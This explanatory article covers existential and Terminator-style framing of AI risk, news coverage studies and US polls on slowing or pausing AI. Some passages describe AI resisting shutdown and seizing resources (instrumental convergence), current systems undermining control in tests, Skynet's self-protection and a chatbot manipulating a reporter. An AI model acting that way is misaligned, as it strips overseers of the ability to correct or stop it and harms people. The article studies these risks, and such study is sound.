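# Existential and Terminator-style framing of AI safety, and public views on restricting AI development

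## What does it mean to frame AI safety as an existential or Terminator-style risk?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. The harms range from biased hiring software and faked images to scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems and die out. News reports, films, campaigners and company leaders often use existential framing, which presents AI safety primarily as a matter of human survival. Some of them also use Terminator-style framing, which borrows the image of hostile machines attacking people, most often from the *Terminator* films. People use this image to mock warnings about AI as well as to give them.

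An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing power over its future. Writers on AI use the term loosely. The philosophy paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among those who seem to treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms, and proposes keeping "existential" chiefly for extinction. That narrower meaning would leave out a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes such a world under "loss of control", which covers both AI systems actively undermining human control and people passively ceding it. The Terminator image leaves out the passive case because it involves no attack.

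### What a frame is

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, start from an influential definition by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who call a frame "a central organizing idea or story line" that gives events their meaning and suggests what a controversy is about. The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, explained that communicators frame an issue by selecting some parts of reality and making them stand out. They can thereby define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though many texts do only some of these.

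Suppose a company announces an AI model that finds security flaws in widely used software without human help. A reporter might write the story in the Pandora's box frame, the storyline that a technology is escaping control and heading for disaster:

> A new AI can break into the software behind banks and hospitals, and its own makers cannot fully explain how. Security experts fear that the technology is moving faster than anyone can contain it.

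Another reporter might choose the social progress frame, the storyline that a technology solves problems and improves lives:

> A new AI can find hidden flaws in the software behind banks and hospitals, so that engineers can repair them before criminals strike. Security experts expect it to do in days what used to take their teams months.

The Pandora's box and social progress frames could both be accurate, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is the machine, as in the Pandora's box frame, the natural remedy is to restrain the company that built it. In the social progress frame, the problem is bad software, so it seems natural to give engineers the tool quickly. Bingaman and colleagues tested both frames, each a single sentence, on American adults in an experiment that also used pictures of a Terminator robot.

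Researchers call it a framing effect when the choice of what to stress changes people's opinions. In one of Entman's examples, a majority of American survey respondents supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Entman cautioned that a frame in a text may not influence its readers. A committed civil libertarian, for example, might reject mandatory testing however the pollster words the question.

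Matthew Nisbet (2009), in *Communicating Climate Change*, stressed that people can use any frame to argue for a policy measure, against it or neither, even if one side uses it more. His history of nuclear power shows how far the dominant frame can shift while the technology stays much the same. American presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon promoted reactors as social progress. In March 1979, *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor meltdown, came out twelve days before the real accident at Three Mile Island. News coverage then framed nuclear power as a technology out of control, and *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare". Nisbet uses the term "frame device" for a picture or catchphrase that evokes a whole frame at once. For AI, the best-known frame device is the Terminator's metal skeleton with red eyes.

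### The film story and the researchers' argument

In *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the US military hands its strategic defense to Skynet, an AI system that starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. Some people survive and fight back. In the first film, Skynet sends an android back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born. In the sequel, a more advanced android hunts him as a boy. The war happens mostly offscreen, and the androids take up most of the running time.

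Researchers argue that developers may one day build AI systems more capable than people, and that those systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend, because it is hard to specify a goal in a way that rules out every harmful shortcut. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* gives the example of an AI that is asked to book a table at a popular restaurant and shuts down phone networks and traffic lights so that no other diner can get there first. A system that has been switched off cannot book the table or do anything else, so almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to prevent shutdown, and to gather resources as well. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. The argument does not depend on androids, a war or any hatred of people. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction,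 told the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports evidence that current AI systems sometimes use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. It describes this as evidence about component capabilities and does not claim that current systems could cause a full loss of control. That would take systems able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of an international expert assessment.

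The Terminator films and the argument that AI poses an existential risk have much in common. In both, people give a powerful system wide responsibilities, its aims diverge from theirs, and they find out too late to correct it. Skynet's motive also fits the argument. A character in the first film explains that Skynet came to see all people as a threat. In the second, its operators panic and "try to pull the plug", and Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to destroy its enemies at home. Skynet is protecting itself so that it can carry out its task, which is close to what researchers mean by instrumental convergence.

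The Terminator films locate the danger in armed robots, whereas the argument for existential risk locates it in an AI's capabilities, which it could use through computer networks, money or people it persuades. The films also show a fairly even fight that people can win, but in the stronger versions of the argument the machines are too far ahead for there to be a fight. Skynet is a single system that suddenly turns on people, while some researchers expect a slower failure in which many systems gain influence over years as people come to depend on them.

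### The dispute over the comparison

Many people who warn about AI avoid comparing the risk to *Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that AI risk does not look much like the film, and that stories of robots that loathe humanity had damaged work on the subject. In 2018 the writer Sam Harris called the idea of spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear", and his guest, the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, complained about journalists who put a *Terminator* picture on every article.

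A pseudonymous writer, skluug, collected these remarks in a 2022 essay, *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*. skluug summarizes the worry in two steps. People may create AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. The films rest on the same two steps, which in skluug's view is why the story is plausible enough to film. Someone who asks whether AI risk is like *Terminator* is asking whether machines might exterminate humanity, not about time travel. An expert who answers "no" and then describes machines exterminating humanity leaves the listener confused or suspicious. skluug called the denial "fundamentally dishonest" when its purpose is to avoid sounding silly, but has since conceded that this charge was too idealistic.

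The essay also makes a strategic case for the framing. The philosopher Toby Ord has credited two 1990s asteroid films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, with helping to win support for asteroid defense, and skluug thought AI safety could benefit in the same way. The precedent is weak because astronomers had recently watched a comet strike Jupiter, so the films dramatized something already in the news. Ord himself was also not optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophes.

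The better reason to avoid the Terminator comparison is what people remember of the films. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who sided with skluug in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, conceded that most viewers recall Arnold Schwarzenegger in a fight. A listener who pictures that may dismiss the worry as absurd. Riley Curtin's *Apocalypse Delayed* quotes Yisong Yue, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, who called many of the films' details "completely ludicrous". Yue did not deny that AI could cause great harm, but objected to how the films depict it. A listener who does take the films seriously may favor the wrong safeguards, such as limits on robots, when the researchers are concerned about software that has no body.

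Other critics dismiss the fear as a product of films. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, includes two speakers who hold that a century of robot-takeover fiction has conditioned the public to expect a takeover. They may well be right about where the fear comes from, but it could still be justified, since people can get correct beliefs from fiction.

skluug has the stronger argument about motive, because Piper and Harris rejected the Terminator comparison over a hatred that the first two films don't give Skynet. People who avoid the comparison have the stronger argument about imagery. The most accurate short answer is probably the one Yglesias suggested, that AI risk resembles Skynet but not the androids. The 2022 essays offered anecdotes rather than data on whether that answer persuades people.

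Yglesias's essay also supports Nisbet's point that a frame is not a policy, since it embraced the *Terminator* comparison but argued against a ban on AI research. In the second film, the heroes try to stop Skynet by destroying the research behind it, and in the third they learn they only delayed it. From this, Yglesias concluded that an American ban would give China the lead, and that the solution is to work out how to build a safe system.

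### Three warnings and a ladder of restrictions

Three public warnings did much to spread the existential frame. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its hundreds of signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, 2025). In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for stopping the development of superhuman AI altogether.

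The book's title was deliberately blunt. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a split between campaigners who think moderation preserves their access to government and industry, and MIRI, which thinks the public is tired of careful messages and might respond to a plain one. A reviewer for Lawfare found the prose persuasive but the thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system.

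All three warnings concern human survival, but they differ in the restrictions they propose. The letter called for a temporary pause, and the book calls for a halt. The statement proposed no restriction, so an executive could sign it and continue building AI.

Proposals to restrict AI form a rough ladder:

| Rung | What it limits | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Child-protection rules | Who may use a released AI system, or what it may show to minors | The building of more capable systems |
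| Required safety testing | Systems that have not passed a set test | Any development that passes |
| Slower pace | The speed at which developers build more capable systems | Continued progress |
| Pause | The training of systems above some threshold, for a fixed time | Existing systems, and development after the pause ends |
| Ban | The building of a named class of systems, with no end date | Whatever falls outside the definition |

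Child-protection rules are a product restriction, which limits what a released AI system may do or who may use it. The other four rungs are development restrictions, which limit building more capable AI. Even on the upper rungs, what a restriction covers depends heavily on its details. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that its pause would not stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market, though someone who read only the headline could easily have thought it would.

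A person's view of one restriction on AI is a poor guide to their view of another. A parent can want strict age limits on chatbots and also want laboratories to build better medical AI as fast as they can. Someone who favors a ban may see safety tests as a token measure, and someone who favors safety tests may oppose a pause because foreign rivals would not observe it. Worry about extinction is also a poor guide to which restrictions a person supports. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on how large they thought the risk was, how confident they felt and how much priority they gave to reducing it. A person could score high on all three and still want only a larger budget for safety research.

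People who put the same odds on disaster can also disagree about when to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act on limited evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait may leave society exposed. Someone who fears delay more than bad rules may support a pause, while someone with the opposite worry may support only testing.

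## How often do the news media present AI as a threat to humanity?

AI scientists often complain that journalists cover their field like a *Terminator* film, and that this coverage makes the public worry about AI. A study of news from 1956 to 2018 tested this belief, which it called the "Terminator Syndrome". The researchers used Google's sentiment analysis software, which scores how positive or negative a text's language is, and did not find the negative tone that the scientists complain of. They were more concerned about the belief itself, because scientists who expect hostile coverage may stop talking to journalists and the public.

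The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because sentiment software measures emotional language, and an article can describe a grave danger in calm words. A sober report that some researchers see a one-in-ten chance of human extinction might score close to neutral, while an enthusiastic review of a film about murderous robots might score as positive. An article split evenly between new medicines and extinction may also score near neutral. Software that reads only text misses pictures of the Terminator, which are a large part of what the scientists object to. Finally, an average over six decades reveals little about any one year, and this one ends four years before the chatbot ChatGPT made AI daily news.

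### Coverage before ChatGPT

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched *USA Today*, the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Post* and the *Washington Post* for articles published between January 2009 and September 2018 that mentioned artificial intelligence. They found 2,485, and trained coders read a sample of 399. About 53% of the sample mentioned at least one benefit of AI and 48% mentioned at least one risk, most often the technology's shortcomings, job losses and threats to privacy. Business was the main topic of more than a third of the articles.

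The coders also rated how specifically each article discussed a risk. Misuse, ethical problems and job losses scored fairly high, while threats to human existence scored low. Newspaper readers in those years probably saw extinction mentioned only in passing, with little explanation of how it could happen. Negative articles became more common in 2018, at the end of the period, and the share that touched on ethics rose to 27%, from 8% the year before.

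The *New York Times* supplied nearly 60% of the articles that Chuan and colleagues found, so their results describe that newspaper more than the American press as a whole. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz had earlier reached a similar conclusion after analyzing 30 years of *Times* coverage. They found it optimistic overall, with growing concern in later years, including concern about losing control of AI.

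Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, covered far more news with a cruder method. Working at Georgetown University, they searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked for phrases that signal one of four frames:

- **Competition:** AI development is a race between countries or companies.
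- **Economic Gold Rush:** AI will create enormous wealth.
- **World Without Work:** AI will replace human workers.
- **Killer Robots:** Weapons will choose and attack targets without human supervision.

In 2015, when campaigners for a ban on such weapons were especially active, the Killer Robots frame was almost as common as Competition. By 2020 it was the least common of the four frames, appearing in 0.2% of that year's AI articles, compared with 1.3% for Competition, 0.6% for Economic Gold Rush and 0.5% for World Without Work. More than 95% of the articles used none of the four frames, and many of those were plain financial reporting.

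The figures are low partly because of the search phrases the researchers used. Their phrases for Killer Robots included "threat to humanity" and "existential risk", but most concerned the law and politics of autonomous weapons. The researchers could easily have missed a story about a superhuman AI that wipes out humanity if the reporter used other words.

The figures also mix newspapers with press-release services. PR Newswire, which distributes company announcements, used the Competition frame 380 times and Killer Robots 27 times. The *New York Times* used Killer Robots 121 times, more often than it used any of the other three frames. Regular *Times* readers would therefore have seen a darker picture of AI than the overall averages suggest.

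### Coverage since ChatGPT

The best numerical support for the belief that coverage is alarmist comes from Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins, who analyzed British headlines about ChatGPT and AI in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, they found that headlines were often sensational and tended to warn of "impending dangers". Only 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI.

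The other 87% of headlines are not necessarily alarmist, since some may be neutral or explanatory, and others may describe dangers much smaller than extinction. Headlines also tend to be more dramatic than their articles. But many people read only the headline, so the finding matters even if the articles were balanced.

A larger and later comparison, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), gives a milder picture. It covers 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, dated January 2022 to September 2024. Piper and Pearman used two language models to classify each article as positive, neutral or negative and to identify the moral of its story. They estimated that 33% of AI articles were negative in the North American outlets (the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and Canada's *Globe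 and Mail*), compared with between 13% and 15% in the other regions.

Much of the apparent alarm about AI in these North American newspapers, however, may reflect how negatively they report the news in general. In the same four newspapers, 41% of the comparison articles on other subjects were negative, a somewhat higher share than for articles about AI. North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than articles from elsewhere, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers adjusted for tone.

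The comparison has two weaknesses. The articles on other subjects came from search results for "AI" that turned out to be mainly about something else, so they are not a fair sample of all news. It is also unclear how the models scored articles that were hardly about AI, because the sentiment questions printed in the paper are about how a story portrays AI.

Piper and Pearman also use "caution" broadly. Their list of cautionary words includes privacy, fairness, transparency and trust, so a story about biased hiring software would count the same as one about extinction. They cite other recent work that found coverage of AI growing more negative, so the trend may support the critics even where the level of negative coverage does not.

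*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines which dangers of AI journalists write about, using 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model classified 12,385 of them, about 40%, as reporting some harm from AI, and sorted the harms into seven categories. An article could fall into several categories.

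In the United States, 37% of the articles that reported harm covered social, economic or environmental damage, and another 31% covered malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Malicious use was the most common category in Britain, at 38%. The category that includes extinction, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", made up 20% in the United States, 21% in Israel, and less in the other four countries.

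The sample leaves out paywalled articles, so it complements the work of Piper and Pearman, who studied North American newspapers, most of which charge readers. Neither sample suggests that most AI news is about catastrophe.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets emphasize different harms from AI. Allaham and colleagues grouped their American articles by the outlet's political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Among articles that reported harm, 37% of those in left-leaning outlets covered social, economic or environmental damage, compared with 26% in right-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets more often covered malicious use (43% against 36%) and discrimination and toxic content (36% against 25%).

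Left- and right-leaning outlets often raised opposite concerns within the same category. In coverage of discrimination, left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of color and on a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match. Right-leaning outlets reported on chatbots biased against conservatives and on an image generator that showed America's founders as people of color.

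Left-leaning outlets' coverage of AI safety focused on unreliable products, such as chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning outlets focused on AI that might cause mass harm or extinction. The researchers based this contrast on selected examples rather than a count, and only about 6% of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets.

Right-leaning media may no longer be the ones that stress extinction. In September 2026, when people from AI companies issued a series of public warnings, *Fox News: Who Cares if AI Kills Us All!* (2026), from the newsletter Decoding Fox News, reviewed 20 hours of the conservative network's programs and concluded that Fox had defended the AI industry. This is weak evidence, because the newsletter is anonymous and hostile to Fox, and the review covered only one week of one network.

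### How much of the coverage is about extinction?

None of these researchers counted the articles that present AI as a threat to human survival. Three of the studies contain a measure that comes close, but each measure takes in other stories as well:

| Analysis | Closest measure | Result | What else it takes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | Articles whose main topic was a threat from AI | 34 of 399 (9%) | Possibly lesser threats |
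| Imbrie and colleagues | Uses of the Killer Robots frame | 480 among 125,567 AI articles (0.4%) | Debates about banning autonomous weapons |
| Allaham and colleagues | American articles on AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20% of articles that reported harm | Products that are merely unreliable |

Only about 40% of the articles in the six-country sample reported any harm, so articles on system safety and failure made up at most roughly 8% of the whole sample. Articles about extinction must be a smaller share. A reasonable guess is that they made up a low single-digit percentage of articles in the openly accessible press up to late 2024, though no one has measured this directly.

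The largest recent study of how people talk about AI also does not establish how often the news media present it as a threat to humanity. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They also interviewed AI professionals. They used software to group words that appear in similar contexts, then labeled each group.

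Anthis and colleagues labeled one group of words from Twitter "Existential Risk"; it included "destroy" and "wipe out". The nearest groups from newspapers were "Dystopia", made up of words about science fiction, and "X-risk Campaigns", which combines "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons". Newspapers may have approached the subject mainly through fiction and weapons campaigns, while Twitter users discussed extinction more directly. But Anthis and colleagues published only a selection of their groups and did not report each group's share of coverage, so their method shows which ideas circulated but cannot show that alarm dominated.

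### The complaint that journalists amplified a panic

One complaint about the press is that journalists gave claims about extinction too much space. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI in the creative industries, blames advertising-funded journalism for a "profound tendency toward apocalyptic framing" and quotes the machine learning professor Zachary Lipton, who called media coverage of AI "sensationalised crap". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies how the media cover technology, argued in a Freethink essay that dystopian depictions of AI had "far outweighed" utopian ones. Weiss-Blatt's examples include a June 2023 cover of *TIME* with the words "The End of Humanity" and a headline that predicted evil robots would "Rise Up Like the Terminator!"

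The complaint that the news media present AI as a threat to humanity is wrong about AI news in general, at least up to 2024. The newspapers that Chuan and colleagues studied mentioned benefits slightly more often than risks, and about two-thirds of the North American articles in the later comparison were neutral or positive. The complaint is much more accurate about British headlines in early 2023. Weiss-Blatt wrote that the mood had since moved from threat toward opportunity, which suggests a temporary rise in alarm in 2023 more than a lasting pattern.

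The second complaint is that journalists repeated the warnings without examining who was behind them. Weiss-Blatt traces many of the warnings to the overlapping movements of rationality, which tries to improve how people reason, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Three wealthy donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for much of the work on existential risk, but reports seldom mentioned them. Reporters also rarely mentioned that the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, had received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021.

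None of the content analyses recorded whether an article named a speaker's funders or quoted an expert who disagreed, so they cannot test this second complaint. The closest evidence comes from Chuan and colleagues, who found that 65% of the articles they studied used company employees as sources and 29% used scientists, so before 2019 reporters relied far more on businesses with products to sell than on scientists.

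Weiss-Blatt reasonably asks journalists to explain who funds warnings about AI, and the request applies equally to claims that the danger is imaginary. But readers can know who funded an argument and still not know whether it is correct.

Both complaints returned in September 2026, this time from the left and the right. Bode's (2026) *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* accused the technology industry of persuading reporters to repeat "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish", but accepted that careless use of AI could kill people on a large scale. On the right, Graham's (2026) Fox News column *BROADCAST BIAS* likened the coverage to past panic over global warming. Linehan's (2026) *Irish Times* column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* made the milder criticism that coverage of the debate left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

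No systematic count of coverage since then seems to exist yet, so it is too early to say whether the balance of AI news has changed. The older figures are a poor guide to this later period because the warnings themselves became a major news story.

### A few stories with very large audiences

A content analysis usually gives every article the same weight regardless of how many people read it. This may explain why the counts differ so much from what many people remember. In 2023, a *Guardian* journalist wrote that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. The investor Ian Hogarth reported that an essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared.

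Weiss-Blatt also cites a *New York Times* article about a disturbing conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up the reporter's marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer called the article one of the paper's most-read stories ever, but it was about a strange product rather than the end of humanity.

These are anecdotes, mostly from people with a stake in the stories, but they fit what journalists told Weiss-Blatt about their trade. Matthew Hutson of the *New Yorker* said people pay more attention to threats than to good news. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, offered a better defense of negative coverage when he said reporters don't hold anyone to account by congratulating a company on its AI.

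Extinction could make up a larger share of what people read about AI than of what is published. If 5 of every 100 articles about AI concerned extinction, and each attracted five times as many readers as an ordinary article, as in the *Guardian* example, extinction would account for about a fifth of all reading about AI. For it to account for half, each of those articles would need about 19 times the usual audience.

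Some stories may well reach that level. Gilmour (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher's Apocalyptic Warning That AI May 'Kill Us All' Sends Chills*, described how a single warning in September 2026 drew responses from liberal and conservative commentators, politicians and investors. A few days later, ABC and NBC led their evening news with the subject, according to Bonilla (2026) in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, a post for a conservative media watchdog. The public radio program On the Media devoted an episode to the dispute, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. People who never look for news about AI would have come across these warnings, while the routine business reports that make up most of the coverage in the content analyses mainly reach people who already follow the industry.

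## How many people want AI development slowed, paused or banned?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most want the government to hold AI companies to safety standards. Almost two-thirds of people support a pause when pollsters ask about it on its own, but 30% or less want development to stop when pollsters also offer a milder restriction, such as slowing down or mandatory safety standards.

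These polls are all American, and people in countries with less negative news about AI may be less worried. Polls also don't show what caused people's opinions. Testing whether frightening messages are a cause requires a randomized experiment.

### Safety standards and testing

Requiring companies to meet safety tests or standards is the mildest restriction on AI development, and also the most popular. In a national Quinnipiac University poll published on September 30, 2026, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The mention of slower development matters because many poll questions about safety rules include no drawback. This drawback was vague, though, and support might have been lower if the question had mentioned a delayed cancer drug.

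Other academic pollsters have found similar majorities for more regulation. In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 and found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much.

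*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, has the most detailed questions about safety rules. Of those voters, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before companies release a model, and 13% opposed it. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Federal testing for national security risks was the least popular form of oversight, with 59% support.

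Many people who want these rules do not trust the government to write them well. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). About six in ten also lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Support for regulation may therefore come as much from distrust of the companies as from trust in the regulators.

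### A slower pace

Several pollsters, including Pew, asked nearly the same question about the pace of AI development in 2026. YouGov, which surveys Americans for the magazine *The Economist*, asked a version in May (The Economist/YouGov, 2026) and another in July (YouGov, 2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, ran their own poll in September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents that poll.

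| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among people who gave a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, from Gottfried and colleagues | February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov | May 9–11 | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov | July 25–27 | 1,559 adult citizens | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

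The May figure of 71% is probably the highest because of the answers on offer. YouGov asked people how they felt about the pace at which AI is advancing, and reported only three answers: too fast, the right pace or too slowly. Three weeks later, 65% told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, and about 12% gave none of the three answers. In July about 11% gave none of them. Without those people the July figure is also 71%, so opinion may not have changed between May and July.

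The AP-NORC poll took place after people at AI companies issued a series of public warnings that month. It gives no sign that the warnings increased the share who think AI is moving too fast, although comparing polls from different organizations is a crude way to look for a change. In January 2026, a Fox News poll found a slightly lower share, 59%, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

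People who tell a pollster that AI is developing "too fast" may support any restriction on it, or none. One person may mean that laboratories should stop training larger models. Another may mean that schools need time to rewrite their exams, or that a chatbot has appeared in their email program and they cannot turn it off.

Associated Press interviews show that these worries can be mixed. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up the *Terminator* films in an interview for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). But Theusch worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take the work, and expected AI to keep evolving whatever anyone did. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, feared that AI would make people lazy and weaken their personal connections, but was not bothered by how fast it was developing.

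A Quinnipiac poll in March found that 51% of adults thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. That doesn't mean they thought it was developing too fast, since someone can be surprised by progress and pleased with it.

The AP-NORC poll came closer to existential risk when it asked about the government's aims. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. The question did not make respondents choose between these aims, so they could call all of them very important. The support for human control is therefore not clear evidence of a mandate to prevent a machine takeover.

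"Human control" can also mean everyday oversight, such as a doctor checking a scan, rather than preventing extinction. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 81% wanted both a human and an AI tool to read their medical scans, even if the tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% would have relied on the tool alone. Some people who told AP-NORC that AI should stay under human control may have had this kind of oversight in mind.

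When Fox News asked registered voters to choose in December 2025, eight in ten favored a careful approach to AI development to manage its risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). The question included the best-known argument against slowing down, so it was a harder test of support for caution than a question about pace alone. But it also made caution easy to choose, because few people would say they oppose being careful.

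### A pause or a ban

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 adults surveyed supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until there was proof that it was safe. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted the survey online for the institute from September 29 to October 5, 2025. This pause could last much longer than the minimum of six months that the institute called for in its open letter two years earlier, since proof of safety may never come.

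The survey also asked about superhuman AI, meaning systems that far outperform the best humans at almost every mental task. Again, 64% of adults opposed building it under present conditions, including 30% who thought nobody should ever build it and about 34% who would allow it once it was proven safe and controllable. Fewer people opposed expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals across many kinds of work. For this, 17% wanted a permanent ban and another 40% wanted a halt until it was safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted either technology as quickly as possible.

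The respondents rated a list of possible reasons for not building superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the share who called each one a good reason:

- Potential human extinction: 66%
- AI systems becoming impossible to control: 66%
- AI replacing human decision-making: 65%
- Power concentrating in whoever creates the technology: 65%
- Systems improving themselves beyond human intervention: 64%
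- The transformation of human society and values: 61%

Extinction tops this list, but the first five reasons are within two points of each other, which is less than the survey's margin of error. Respondents were also shown extinction as an option rather than having to think of it themselves. The same adults were just as ready to accept reasons for building superhuman AI. Solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop it for 67%, and creating abundance was for 66%. A typical respondent seems to have found both sides' arguments reasonable but favored caution.

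The September 2026 Quinnipiac poll asked which of four courses for American AI companies came closest to respondents' views. Thirty percent chose stopping development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, an article on another September 2026 poll, also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

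In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Even if everyone who wanted to stop AI development was in this group, about six in ten of the group would have chosen a milder option or given no answer. This is the best polling evidence that fear of extinction and support for halting AI are different opinions. The 35% of adults who were "somewhat concerned" may include people who think extinction is unlikely but worth preventing.

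The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to compare three policies, two at a time: mandatory safety standards, no regulation, and a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. They preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

People can also oppose a technology without supporting a law against it. In a late September 2026 Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered voters, 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over such a system (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Some of that 58% surely want a ban, but others may think the companies are making a mistake without wanting the government to decide what they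 can build.

### How the choice of answers changes the result

Three pollsters asked about nearly the same proposal, to stop building more powerful AI until it is safe. Support varied from 21% to 64%:

| What people could choose | Share in favor of stopping | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose an immediate pause until there is proof of safety | 64% | Future of Life Institute |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
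| One of four courses, including a stop and a slowdown | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| A temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute |

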